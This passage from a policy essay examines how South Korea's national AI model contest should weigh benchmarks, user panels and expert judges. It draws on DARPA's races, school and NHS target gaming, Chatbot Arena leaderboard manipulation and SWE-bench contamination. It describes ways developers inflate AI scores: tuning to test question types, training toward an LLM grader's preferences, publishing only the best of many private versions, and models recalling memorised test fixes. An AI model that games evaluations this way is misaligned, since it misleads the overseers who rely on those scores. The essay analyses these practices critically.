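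Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. The top score also fell, by about 5.5 points per extra competitor, when a problem belonged to a single field, such as geometry, and had a standard method of solution. But it rose by about 2.2 points when a problem combined several fields and nobody could be sure which approach would work, because more people tried more approaches and only one had to be very good. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) later found that the most skilled competitors, unlike most of the others, did better when they faced more rivals.

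These are short contests between individuals, and going from 15 programmers to 20 is very different from going from four AI companies to five. Still, the distinction between routine and uncertain problems probably applies here too. If building a national model mostly means applying known methods with enough chips, two or three well-funded teams may be enough. If it depends on finding a better method, extra entrants are more valuable. South Korea's late entrant did produce the highest AAII score, but that is only one case.

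### The DARPA Grand Challenges

The US government has run a successful contest of this kind. In 2004, DARPA, the defence research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set out on 13 March. The best covered about seven miles, and DARPA did not award the prize.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles. Five vehicles completed the course, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours 53 minutes. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that it received 195 applications, 160 of them from teams that had not applied for the first race. It chose 23 starters by watching videos, visiting 118 teams and holding a qualifying event.

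It would have been very difficult to fake a finish:

- DARPA closed the land around the route to the teams ten weeks before the race.
- The teams received the exact route only two hours before they started. According to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, it came as a computer file of 2,935 GPS points, with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor.
- The rules banned people from the vehicles (and animals). DARPA tracked each vehicle and sent staff behind it in a truck with a remote stop switch.
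- The course had more than 50 sharp turns, with soft sand beside much of the track and a steep mountain pass near the end. A vehicle had to deal with all of it to finish.

The teams knew the race would be in a desert and practised for it. Stanley had driven many hundreds of miles by itself in preparation. But a vehicle that has practised on desert tracks and can then drive along one it has never seen has the skill DARPA was paying for, so preparing for the test was nearly the same as improving the vehicle.

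DARPA credits the competition with the rapid improvement between the two races. That is plausible, though DARPA was reporting on its own programme and nobody knows what the same engineers would have achieved with ordinary grants. The second race was good evidence that the vehicles could cross a desert, but much weaker evidence that Stanley, the winner, was the best of them. Stanley finished only about 11 minutes ahead of the second-place vehicle after nearly seven hours of driving, and each vehicle ran the course once.

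A ministry might also, like DARPA, be willing to pay nobody if no entry is good enough. A tournament that must keep two of its last three teams will produce two finalists even if all three models are poor.

### Whether the score ranks what the sponsor wants

In Lazear and Rosen's model, contestants produce something that their employer sells at a fixed price, so a higher result is always worth more to the employer. In a benchmark contest, a higher score may not be worth more to the government. An extra point in the numerical example was worth 2.26 billion won to a developer, and it would be worth as much if it came from training the model specifically on the test's question types. A larger prize or a less noisy test would also encourage that kind of training.

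The desert race came close to testing for what DARPA wanted. The armed forces needed vehicles that could carry supplies over rough ground, and DARPA chose the route that best matched the conditions its forces faced overseas. But the race left out most of the work of planning a route, because DARPA gave teams a file of GPS points, which many copied into their machines. DARPA also acknowledged that driving safely in all environments remained a challenge, and that future vehicles would have to work among soldiers on foot and in cities. Crossing the desert was little evidence that a vehicle could do either.

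The AAII is further from what a ministry wants, although some of its nine tests, which 서 lists, are closer than others. One uses work tasks from real occupations, and others involve using a bank's software tools or reading long documents, all of which a public office might need. Others consist of very hard questions in physics and other sciences. Most offices will never ask such questions, so a ministry that rewards the answers is treating them as a sign of some broader ability. Since the index is in English, a model could do well on all nine tests and still write clumsy letters to Korean taxpayers.

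A ministry could set a test more like DARPA's by choosing one real job. For example, it could give each model the letters a tax office receives next month and have staff check every reply for mistakes. The teams could practise on older letters as much as they liked, because that would make their models better at the job. But the result would mainly be evidence about tax letters, and South Korea wants a model for many uses, so it would need many such trials, which would be expensive. DARPA spent about $7.8 million, nearly four times the prize, on running the 2005 contest, which tested a single skill.

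## The case that rewarding a score makes it a worse measure

A test as realistic as DARPA's desert race is expensive, so most governments will use something cheaper. Sceptics argue that a state prize makes the cheaper test a worse measure, because developers start working to raise the score itself, and public money pays for that work.

Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, made this argument about South Korea's tournament in a newspaper column, *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는* (2026), the day after the ministry eliminated Motif. He wrote that a developer could generate artificial training data to match the published question types. Where another language model marks the answers, the developer could train on the style of answer that the marker prefers. He thought a company whose ranking affects its investors and customers has good reason to do this, and he did not see it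 mainly as cheating. He doubted that a government should take the resulting score at face value when it decides which AI to support.

In a second column, Lee Seung-hyun imagined that the national model had been chosen by AAII score alone. He argued that from the next round every team would work only on that score, and hundreds of billions of won would be spent moving Korean models up a private San Francisco company's leaderboard. He noted that the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't name a benchmark, which he took to be deliberate, since any named benchmark would become a target. According to 서, Lee proposed on social media that the ministry use an index like the AAII only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30% of the score. Lee wrote that with any more weight, the national budget would be optimised for a foreign leaderboard.

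The AAII's 25 points in August were already within that range. Lee Seung-hyun thought the ministry had designed the scoring fairly well. His main criticism was that the ministry hadn't explained beforehand what the 25 points were for. His argument is therefore an answer to Motif, which wanted the AAII to count for more.

### Tasks that compete for the same effort

The contestants in Lazear and Rosen's model choose only how hard to work, but a real developer also chooses what to work on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this choice in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, starting from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills in the test.

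Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest case is a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure how quickly the builder finishes, but not how much care goes into the details. The builder has a limited amount of attention to divide between speed and care, and is happy to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. A job done with no care at all is worthless to the homeowner. There are three ways to pay:

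- With a bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed earns extra money and an hour spent on care earns nothing. The builder puts every hour into speed, and the job is worthless.
- With a penalty for speed, the builder neglects speed altogether.
- With a fixed wage, the builder earns the same however the hours are divided, and so is willing to divide them as the homeowner asks.

The fixed wage is best, even though the homeowner could measure speed perfectly well and even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

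In less extreme cases some reward is worthwhile, but it should be smaller than the measured work alone would justify. Leaving out an adjustment for luck, and assuming that the person does some of both tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula comes to:

*best reward = B₁ − B₂ × d*

The best reward for a unit of measured work is B₁ − B₂ × d, where B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose a unit of benchmark work is worth 5 to a ministry, a unit of safety work is worth 8, and each unit of benchmark work displaces half a unit of safety work. The best reward is then 5 − 8 × 0.5 = 1. If each unit of benchmark work displaced 0.7 units of safety work, the result would be below zero, and the ministry should not reward the benchmark at all. If benchmark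 work made safety work easier, d would be negative and the reward should be higher than 5.

This argument for weaker incentives assumes that people will do some unmeasured work anyway. Holmstrom and Milgrom make that assumption explicit for teachers, who presumably care whether their pupils can think. It is less clear that an AI company with a fixed grant would spend it on safety. Its customers and reputation give it some reason to, but if those reasons are weak, a ministry that reduces the rewards for high scores may get less work of every kind.

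Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the tasks, so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest. A ministry could reward one group for its model's scores and pay a second group a fixed sum to make the model safer. This would be hard to arrange if much of the safety work has to happen during training, which the first group controls.

### An invented team with 100 engineer-weeks

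To see how scoring rules direct effort, suppose a team has 100 engineer-weeks before the next evaluation. Each week of tuning for the test adds 0.10 points to its benchmark score, a week of work on general ability adds 0.06, and a week of work on safety adds 0.02.

If the benchmark alone decides the contest, the team should spend all 100 weeks on tuning, which would gain it 10 points. A more public-spirited team that split its time equally between general ability and safety would gain only 4 points and might be eliminated as a result.

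Now suppose the ministry can add two more tests. In a trial of ordinary office work, a week spent on general ability adds 0.10 points and other work adds nothing. In a safety test, a week spent on safety adds 0.10 points and other work adds nothing. The ministry can also give marks for a company's past record, which new work cannot change. The table shows what one week of work adds to the total score under different weights.

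| Weights | Tuning | General ability | Safety | Where the weeks go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 100% | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.020 | Tuning |
| Benchmark 25%, past record 75% | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.005 | Tuning |
| Benchmark 75%, office trial 25% | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.015 | Tuning |
| Benchmark 50%, office trial 50% | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.010 | General ability |
| Benchmark 25%, office trial 50%, safety test 25% | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.030 | General ability |
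| Benchmark 25%, office trial 25%, safety test 50% | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.055 | Safety |

Cutting the benchmark's weight to 25% makes no difference if the other marks are for a team's past record, because all three kinds of work lose value in the same proportion and tuning is still the best use of a week. A lower weight helps only if the remaining marks reward the work that the benchmark neglects. How much it helps also depends on how easily a team can tune for those marks, for example by polishing its website before a user test.

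Competing teams can also spend no time on safety even when it makes up a quarter of the marks. In South Korea's second round, safety was worth only about 2 points out of 100, if all the fields of the NIA benchmark counted equally.

A real team would spread its time more than this, because the easiest gains come first. Suppose each week of one kind of work is worth 0.001 points less than the week before. With the benchmark alone, the team would then spend 70 weeks on tuning, 30 on general ability and none on safety. If the ministry raised the value of the first week of safety work from 0.02 to 0.06, the split would become 60, 20 and 20, with half of the new safety time taken from general ability.

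The team tunes because a week of tuning adds more points than a week spent on general ability. If a week of tuning added only 0.05 points, less than a week spent on general ability, the first team would spend all its time on general ability, even with the benchmark at 100%. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) analysed pay that depends on something other than the employer's real goal. He concluded that such pay will generally not produce the best possible incentives, and that its effectiveness depends on how the measure relates to the goal.

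A ministry that relies on old results can easily misjudge how well a benchmark score tracks general ability. Among teams that had never tuned for the benchmark, differences in score would come mostly from general ability, so the benchmark would look like an excellent guide. But the ministry could not tell from those results how easily a team could raise its score by tuning for the benchmark once there was a prize.

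### Cheating in Chicago's schools

Schools provide some of the best evidence on what people do when a test starts to matter more. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. They had every answer given by pupils in grades 3 to 7 of Chicago's public schools from 1993 to 2000.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs in each class. One was an unexpectedly large rise in scores followed by little or no gain the next year. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either can happen by chance, so they counted how many more classes showed both signs than chance would predict. For example, if 5% of 1,000 honest classes show the first sign, 5% show the second, and the two are unrelated, only two or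 three classes should show both. If 40 do, chance is probably not the only cause.

They found cheating in about 200 classrooms a year, or 4 to 5% of the total. This is probably an underestimate, because the method was designed to catch altered answer sheets and would usually miss other cheating, such as a teacher allowing extra time. Pupils in the suspicious classes lost most of their gains the following year, while pupils in classes with large gains but normal answers kept most of theirs.

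In 1996 Chicago began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and requiring pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score to move up. Cheating by teachers then rose sharply in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils, but not in classrooms with average or better ones. The teachers who responded by cheating seem to have been those whose pupils were most at risk of missing the cutoffs.

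Jacob and Levitt found no detectable cheating in at least 95% of classrooms in a typical year, which should somewhat reassure a ministry. But they were looking for fraud, and they checked that they were not mistaking teachers who concentrated on particular topics for cheats. Their figures therefore exclude most of what critics mean by teaching to the test. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the cheating they measured would be training on the actual test questions.

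A retest can help separate real gains from false ones. Jacob and Levitt describe an earlier investigation in which 23 suspect Chicago schools and 17 comparison schools took a second version of the test under tighter supervision. The suspect schools did much worse.

### Waiting times in England

The English health service used targets on a much larger scale. From 2001 the government gave each hospital trust a public rating of zero to three stars, and later extended the ratings to ambulance services and other organisations. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe a system with about 50 kinds of target, in which a few targets mattered most and managers of badly rated organisations risked losing their jobs.

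Reported waiting times fell sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments dropped from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April to June 2004. According to official figures, almost nobody in England was waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission by March 2003. In the other three UK countries, which did not use star ratings, the share of people on waiting lists who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

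Some of this improvement was false or made other care worse. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their records so that responses appeared to take less than eight minutes. Hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they could be sure of seeing them within four hours of arrival. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. This is very close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, since the rewarded appointments took time away from the unrewarded ones.

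In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures. Nobody checked the data systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real. Patient surveys suggest that some of it was, since the share of patients who reported spending less than four hours in accident and emergency rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. But the official figure for 2004/05 was 96%, so patients' accounts support a smaller improvement.

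#### The ambulance services' real gains

Bevan later made a stronger case for the targets in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009). The paper studied the target that ambulances should reach 75% of possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Three English services met it in 2000–2001, before star ratings covered them, and 26 of 31 met it by 2004–2005. Wales had the same target and deadline but did not publicly rank its services, and its ambulances reached fewer than 60% of such calls in time. The Welsh government responded by lowering the target.

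False records can explain only part of the English gains. Inspectors estimated that the worst "corrections" had improved a service's figures by at most 6%, but performance had risen by up to 20%. Some services had also made changes that would plausibly speed up their ambulances. In Essex, for example, new managers bought vehicles and improved staffing.

A harder problem is that each service decided for itself which calls were life-threatening. The proportion of calls classified this way varied fivefold between services, and staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to meet the target. Inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

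The star ratings had no eight-minute target for less urgent calls. In both 2000–2001 and 2004–2005, only one service reached 75% of those calls within eight minutes. So the reward improved the work it covered and did little for the rest. But if total effort had been fixed, as in the example of the 100 engineer-weeks, we would expect less urgent calls to have become much slower. Most of the extra effort apparently wasn't taken from those calls. A tournament might likewise get developers to do more work in total without making safety worse.

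Bevan and Hamblin argue that a target nobody has any reason to game is probably too weak to change anything, so governments should build in checks against gaming from the start. This is a good answer for a government that wants every ambulance service to improve, but less reassuring for one that wants to know which service is best. Suppose an honest service reaches 74% of calls in time, and another reaches 70% but adds six points by altering its records. Both may be much faster than they were before the target, but the worse service meets a 75% target that the better one misses.

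### A pass mark or a smaller weight

Lee Seung-hyun's pass mark would remove the reward for points above the line, so a team comfortably past it could work on other things. But teams near the line would have more reason to tune than before. Jacob and Levitt warn particularly about rules with a sharp cutoff, and Bevan and Hood found that ambulance services tried to reach 75% but not to exceed it.

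The ministry would also have to set the pass mark at the right level. In August, a pass mark of 30 on the AAII would have let all four Korean teams through, and Motif would still have come last on the other 75 points. A pass mark of 36 would have eliminated LG and SK Telecom, the team that finished first overall.

Keeping the AAII at 20 to 30% of the score avoids a sudden cutoff, but teams still have a reason to tune their models for it. AfterQuery reportedly offered to raise the Korean teams' benchmark scores when the AAII was worth 25%. The effect of that weight depends on what earns the other 75%, as the example of the invented team shows.

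Lee Seung-hyun wants the ministry to replace users' impressions with figures that others can reproduce, such as response times, running costs and results from trials in industry and public services. These figures would become targets too, but some might be fairly harmless, because users usually want a model that answers faster or runs more cheaply.

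## The case for judges, or for funding without elimination

Measuring speed and running cost still leaves out much of what people need from a model. A test covers only the failures its designers thought of, but someone using the model for ordinary work may notice others, such as letters that sound rude in Korean or a regulation the model invented. Some critics of benchmarks therefore want experts and users to have more say. Others question whether a government should eliminate teams at all.

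### Why the Korean ministry asked users

서 reports that Kim Kyung-man, the head of the ministry's AI policy office, defended the user marks and the extra expert marks for practical use, saying they served the project's purpose. The science minister wants models that industry and universities can use immediately, and he admitted that developers still find the current ones lacking.

The surviving company that wanted benchmarks to count for less argued that developers can raise even a fairly small model's score on a benchmark by concentrating on it. The company has its own interest in the rules, but Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, also said that a gap between benchmark results and real usefulness is unavoidable.

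안 (2026), a columnist who teaches at Sejong University, defends Motif's elimination as a sensible procurement decision in *독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*. 안 argues that the ministry was choosing an organisation to run a national model for years, so it had to consider each company's money, staff and ways of reaching users. In 안's view, Motif's model performed well but was not yet a product. No benchmark measures whether a company will still be running its model in five years. Experts can at least ask about this, though they may predict it poorly.

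### How far to trust the panels

Ten experts and 185 citizens sound like small samples. Whether they are too small depends on how much the members disagreed and how large the gaps between teams were. If individual marks have a standard deviation of *s*, a panel has *n* members, and each member's marks for two teams are unrelated, then the 95% margin of error on the gap between those teams is:

*margin = 1.96 × √2 × s / √n ≈ 2.77 × s / √n*

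Suppose *s* is a fifth of the marks available, which is one point on a five-point scale.

| Panel | Members | Margin of error on a gap | Actual gap, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 185 | 0.4 out of 10 | 1.9 |
| Start-up heads | 49 | 1.2 out of 15 | 3.2 |
| Experts | 10 | 6.1 out of 35 | 2.4 |

On these assumptions, chance is unlikely to explain Motif's low user marks, especially as both user panels put it last. The experts' marks are much weaker evidence, because their gap would exceed the margin only if the experts agreed closely, with *s* below about 2.7 marks out of 35. Their marks carried the most points of any human judgement in the contest, but may have been the least useful to the ministry for identifying the better team.

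A bigger panel would not remove a bias that all its members share. 안 points out that the start-up heads gave the four models an average of 3.51 out of five and the citizens gave them 3.52, and takes this as a good indication of the quality of Korean models. But the developers' names or a clumsy interface could have swayed both panels.

Hiding the names would not remove the effects of style. On compar:IA, a site backed by the French government, people compare models' answers and vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 of the site's French-language votes, covering 116 models. Among the presentation features it measured, bold type and a varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning. This doesn't prove that bold type wins votes, since well-organised answers may use more of it. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the site, warns that people may also trust faster answers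 more, and that some may vote without carefully reading both answers.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also exploit votes deliberately. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking that AI companies care about a great deal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers.

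Singh and colleagues found that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google had ten private models on the site in early 2025. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

One experiment tested how much entering a model more than once could help. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

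Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit noise by publishing only its best result. The margins were about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would therefore score roughly 20 points too high on average. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 20-point lead means winning only about 53% of votes, but it can move a model up several places.

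Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another gives about 50 from testing 20. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the gain fades as new votes arrive. This is a reasonable defence of a permanent leaderboard, but it would help a ministry less, because a ministry has to decide on a fixed date and can't wait for the gain to fade.

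#### Unequal access to data

Developers also receive the prompts that users send to their models, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%. Arena answered that open models accounted for 40.9%. The two figures for open models differ mostly because they count different models. Singh and colleagues' own figures give open models 38.6% if we include those that people can download but whose makers don't release everything needed to rebuild them.

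The site also showed some developers' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It may do so, but it also gives the leading developers more data to help them stay ahead.

The extra data could be valuable because people repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training data that came from the site. They compared each copy with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

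| Training data from the site | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objected that the result did not apply to the site itself, because a language model had judged the ArenaHard answers instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the site's rankings. But by Goodhart's law, that correlation may not hold once a developer trains for one of the two. The experiment is good evidence that training on the site's prompts improves a model's answers to similar prompts but not its general knowledge. It doesn't measure how many human votes a developer could gain.

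#### Removed models and proposed reforms

Singh and colleagues also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned on the prompts people sent before it was retired, even if later users ask for different things. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, altered the ranking of the others.

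Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters models on the site. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently, limit private versions, choose more fairly which models to show, and retire models openly and evenly. Arena promised to mark retired models and to state clearly that any developer could test several versions. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten at once, the released model's score would stay provisional until that model received 2,000 new votes. Arena's changes would still let developers keep bad results private.

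Outsiders can also manipulate the rankings. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated several kinds of manipulation using more than 100,000 past votes for 55 models. Each kind could raise a model by up to 15 or 20 places, and combining them could raise one by up to 45. The weakness comes from the standard method of turning votes into rankings, so it affects leaderboards run by honest organisers too. Fleisig and colleagues also found it surprisingly easy to work out which unnamed model had written an answer, which supports the Korean government's worry about blind testing.

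South Korea's panels were harder to manipulate in these ways because the ministry chose the voters and filtered out block votes. But a team preparing for the third round could run private user tests and submit the version people liked best. That would be ordinary product development, unless people preferred that version for superficial formatting such as bold type.

### Measuring the work instead

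Lee Seung-hyun's proposal to replace impressions with reproducible figures would deal with some of these problems. Park Seung-hee of the software company Nara Knowledge Information said the ministry should record which version of a model it tested, and with which tools, so that others could repeat the test.

Suppose a city office gives two models the same 200 requests from residents through the same interface, and staff check every reply. Each failure takes staff ten minutes to fix and costs 5,000 won.

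| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies | 160 | 180 |
| Average delay | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Running cost per request | 300 won | 600 won |
| Total running cost | 60,000 won | 120,000 won |
| Cost of putting failures right | 200,000 won | 100,000 won |
| Total cost | 260,000 won | 220,000 won |

A user panel might well prefer Model A, because it answers faster and most of its replies are fine. Model B costs twice as much to run but saves the office money, so ranking the models on running cost alone would also have led to the wrong choice.

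Somebody still has to decide what counts as a correct reply, and the total leaves out any mistake the staff don't notice. A flat 5,000 won is also far too little for an error that costs a resident a benefit payment. But people can argue about these assumptions openly and change them, which is harder to do with a single mark out of 35.

### Supporting teams without knocking them out

Better trials would improve the choice between teams, but elimination has drawbacks even when the choice is right. In *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), an industry official says people might see eliminated companies as technically weak. Kim Jang-hyun, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, wants the country to find ways to use the losers' abilities too. An office that needs a cheap model for one narrow task may be best served by a company that came fourth.

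Other critics would put more money into a single effort. The government plans to spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a separate programme, starting in March 2027, to build a model as capable as the world's best. That is about 39 times the expected cost of six months' chip rental for the three surviving teams.

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, told Lee Gyu-lee that once Korea has a frontier model, companies and public bodies will probably use it instead of the tournament's winners. He doubted the need to continue the tournament just to comply with the policy, and suggested that concentrating resources on frontier AI could be more effective. Nam reports the minister's answer that not every industry needs an enormous model, and that cost, speed, security and specialisation matter too. The minister also wants frontier AI to deal with cybersecurity threats. Lee Seong-yeob's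 argument works best if the frontier programme succeeds and the model is cheap enough for everyday work. If either condition fails, the smaller models will still be useful.

Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, was more cautious. He pointed out that the tournament had itself begun as an attempt to build a frontier model and next year's frontier will differ from today's. He wants the government to define its goal and timetable first, consider upgrading existing models, and avoid paying twice for the same datasets.

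Concentrating the money would not spare the government from choosing between developers. It would have to choose earlier, probably with less evidence.

### How other governments choose

The European Union has made such an early choice. On 13 February, the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition to train one model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. The winner would receive up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputing network, for a year. Applicants had two months to submit proposals. On 19 June, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) named a group led by the Italian company Domyn. The group had yet to build the model, which is meant to cover all 24 official EU languages. An earlier EU contest had split its support among five teams. They had to develop models with at least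 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

Japan supports many more projects at once through its GENIAC programme. *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026), from the industry ministry METI, lists three earlier cycles since February 2024. For the fourth, the government chose 16 projects through a public call for proposals and is subsidising their computing costs. NEDO, the agency that runs the scheme, pays half the costs for large companies and two thirds for smaller ones, normally for six months.

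Japan also pays for results in practical use. METI and NEDO's *GENIACｰPRIZE（NEDO懸賞金活用型プログラム）の概要* describes prizes worth about 780 million yen in total. In one category, developers apply together with an organisation that uses their AI agent, for example in customer support, and judges look for demonstrated results that change how the organisation works. This comes close to buying a model on its performance, although judges still choose the winners.

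India's government opened a call for proposals on 30 January 2025. According to IndiaAI, the body in charge, start-ups and researchers could propose large or small language models, including models for a particular field. IndiaAI planned to invite shortlisted applicants to give a detailed presentation before it signed funding or investment agreements.

Germany uses judges but still eliminates teams. *Next Frontier AI*, a contest run by SPRIND, the country's agency for breakthrough innovation, starts with up to ten teams and cuts them to six and then three over 24 months. Each team can receive up to €3 million in the first stage, €8 million in the second and €15.5 million in the third. Next Frontier AI's *Meet the jury* explains that the judges look for approaches that could shift the world frontier and drop teams whose work would be useful but only regional. Judges with that instruction might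 reject the kind of model that South Korea's ministry wants for its offices and factories.

### What it costs to judge proposals

Developers can exaggerate in a proposal even more easily than they can inflate a benchmark score. A developer has to build a working model before Artificial Analysis can test it, but can promise one in a few pages. The funder may not discover for a year that the promise was unrealistic, and if it backed only one team, it will have no alternative.

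Funders look for evidence in an applicant's past work, which tends to help established companies. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) lists the EU's entry conditions, which included experience of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters. A new company with a better method but no such model could not have led a bid on its own record. Japan requires companies to pay part of the cost, which favours those with cash, although a higher subsidy for smaller firms partly offsets this.

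Past work can still be good evidence. 안 explains that Motif, which looks like an unknown newcomer, came out of Moreh, a company founded in 2020 by researchers who had built a Korean supercomputer. Moreh released a 102-billion-parameter Korean model in late 2024. A jury that looked into this history might have predicted Motif's success without any benchmark.

Companies can also arrange their business to please judges. The experts praised Upstage's link with the Daum portal, which came from Upstage's contract in May 2026 to buy the portal's operator. One reason the company gave was to bring its national model to the public. 안 thinks Upstage's main motive was probably to grow before listing on the stock market, but objects to treating the purchase as evidence of demand. When another company's portal chooses a model, an outsider has judged it worth using, but a developer can put its model on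 its own portal regardless of quality.

Paying developers by how many people use their models would create the same problem on a larger scale. SK Telecom has mobile subscribers and LG has household devices, so either could put a mediocre model in front of millions of people. A government could count only customers who were free to choose their supplier, or only tasks that customers checked. It would then have to decide whether to keep funding projects that few customers chose, and dropping them would still be elimination, but later and without a published ranking.

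## Does gaming change who wins?

A government can accept inflated scores as long as the best team still wins. Suppose two teams' models would score 60 and 55 if neither team had prepared for the test.

| | Score without tuning | Both teams gain 8 points | Team A gains 2, Team B gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 60 | 68 | 62 |
| Team B | 55 | 63 | 65 |

Suppose Team A's model is really five points better than Team B's, and both teams tune their models to the benchmark. If Team A gains at least as much from tuning as Team B, Team A still wins. If Team B gains ten points and Team A gains two, Team B wins and the ministry picks the worse model. Tuning reverses the order only when Team B's gain exceeds Team A's by more than the five-point difference in quality.

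### Coding tests in 2026

Recent studies of coding agents suggest that the gains differ between models, though not always by enough to change their ranking. Many of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects. For each problem, the model works in the project's code and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Because the projects are popular and public, their code, and often the fixes, may be in the models' training data.

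In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this familiarity helps by disguising the projects. They kept each underlying problem the same but reworded its description, renamed files and functions (a component called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered the code within files, and rewrote some of it without changing what it did.

| Model | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Drop in points |
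|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |

DeepSeek-v4-Flash stayed far ahead, but GPT-5.4-mini and GPT 5.1 swapped places. GPT-5.4-mini went from 2.2 points ahead of GPT 5.1 to 0.6 behind. With 500 problems, the margin of error on the gap between two such models is about six points if their successes are unrelated, so neither lead is strong evidence that one model is better.

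To check whether the disguise simply made the problems harder, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems that dated from after its release. It solved 17.27% of them with or without the disguise. That is only 19 solved problems and one model, but it supports their view that the models had been relying on things they recognised. In a separate experiment, people described the SWE-bench problems to each model bit by bit without showing it any code. For every model, more than 65% of the problems produced clear evidence of leakage, and for more than 18% the model could recall parts of the actual fix or the tests.

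Some of this familiarity is useful, since a programmer who works on one of these projects would want a model already trained on its code. It would help a ministry much less if the ministry's systems run on private code that no model has been trained on.

AI companies have become cautious about SWE-bench Verified. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because of contamination, and Anthropic screened it for problems that its Opus 4.7 model seemed to have memorised and excluded them from its headline figures. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed and attributed 59.4% of the failures to flawed tests, according to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026).

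Newer tests have needed repairs as well. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that engineers and AI agents reviewed the 731 tasks of another coding benchmark and repaired or retired 480 of them. The new version stops agents from looking up answers during the test, but it can't undo anything a model memorised in training. The best systems now solve almost every task, so only the hardest tasks still separate them. A ministry that compared these systems on the full set might be ranking them largely by luck.

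### Rankings of public models

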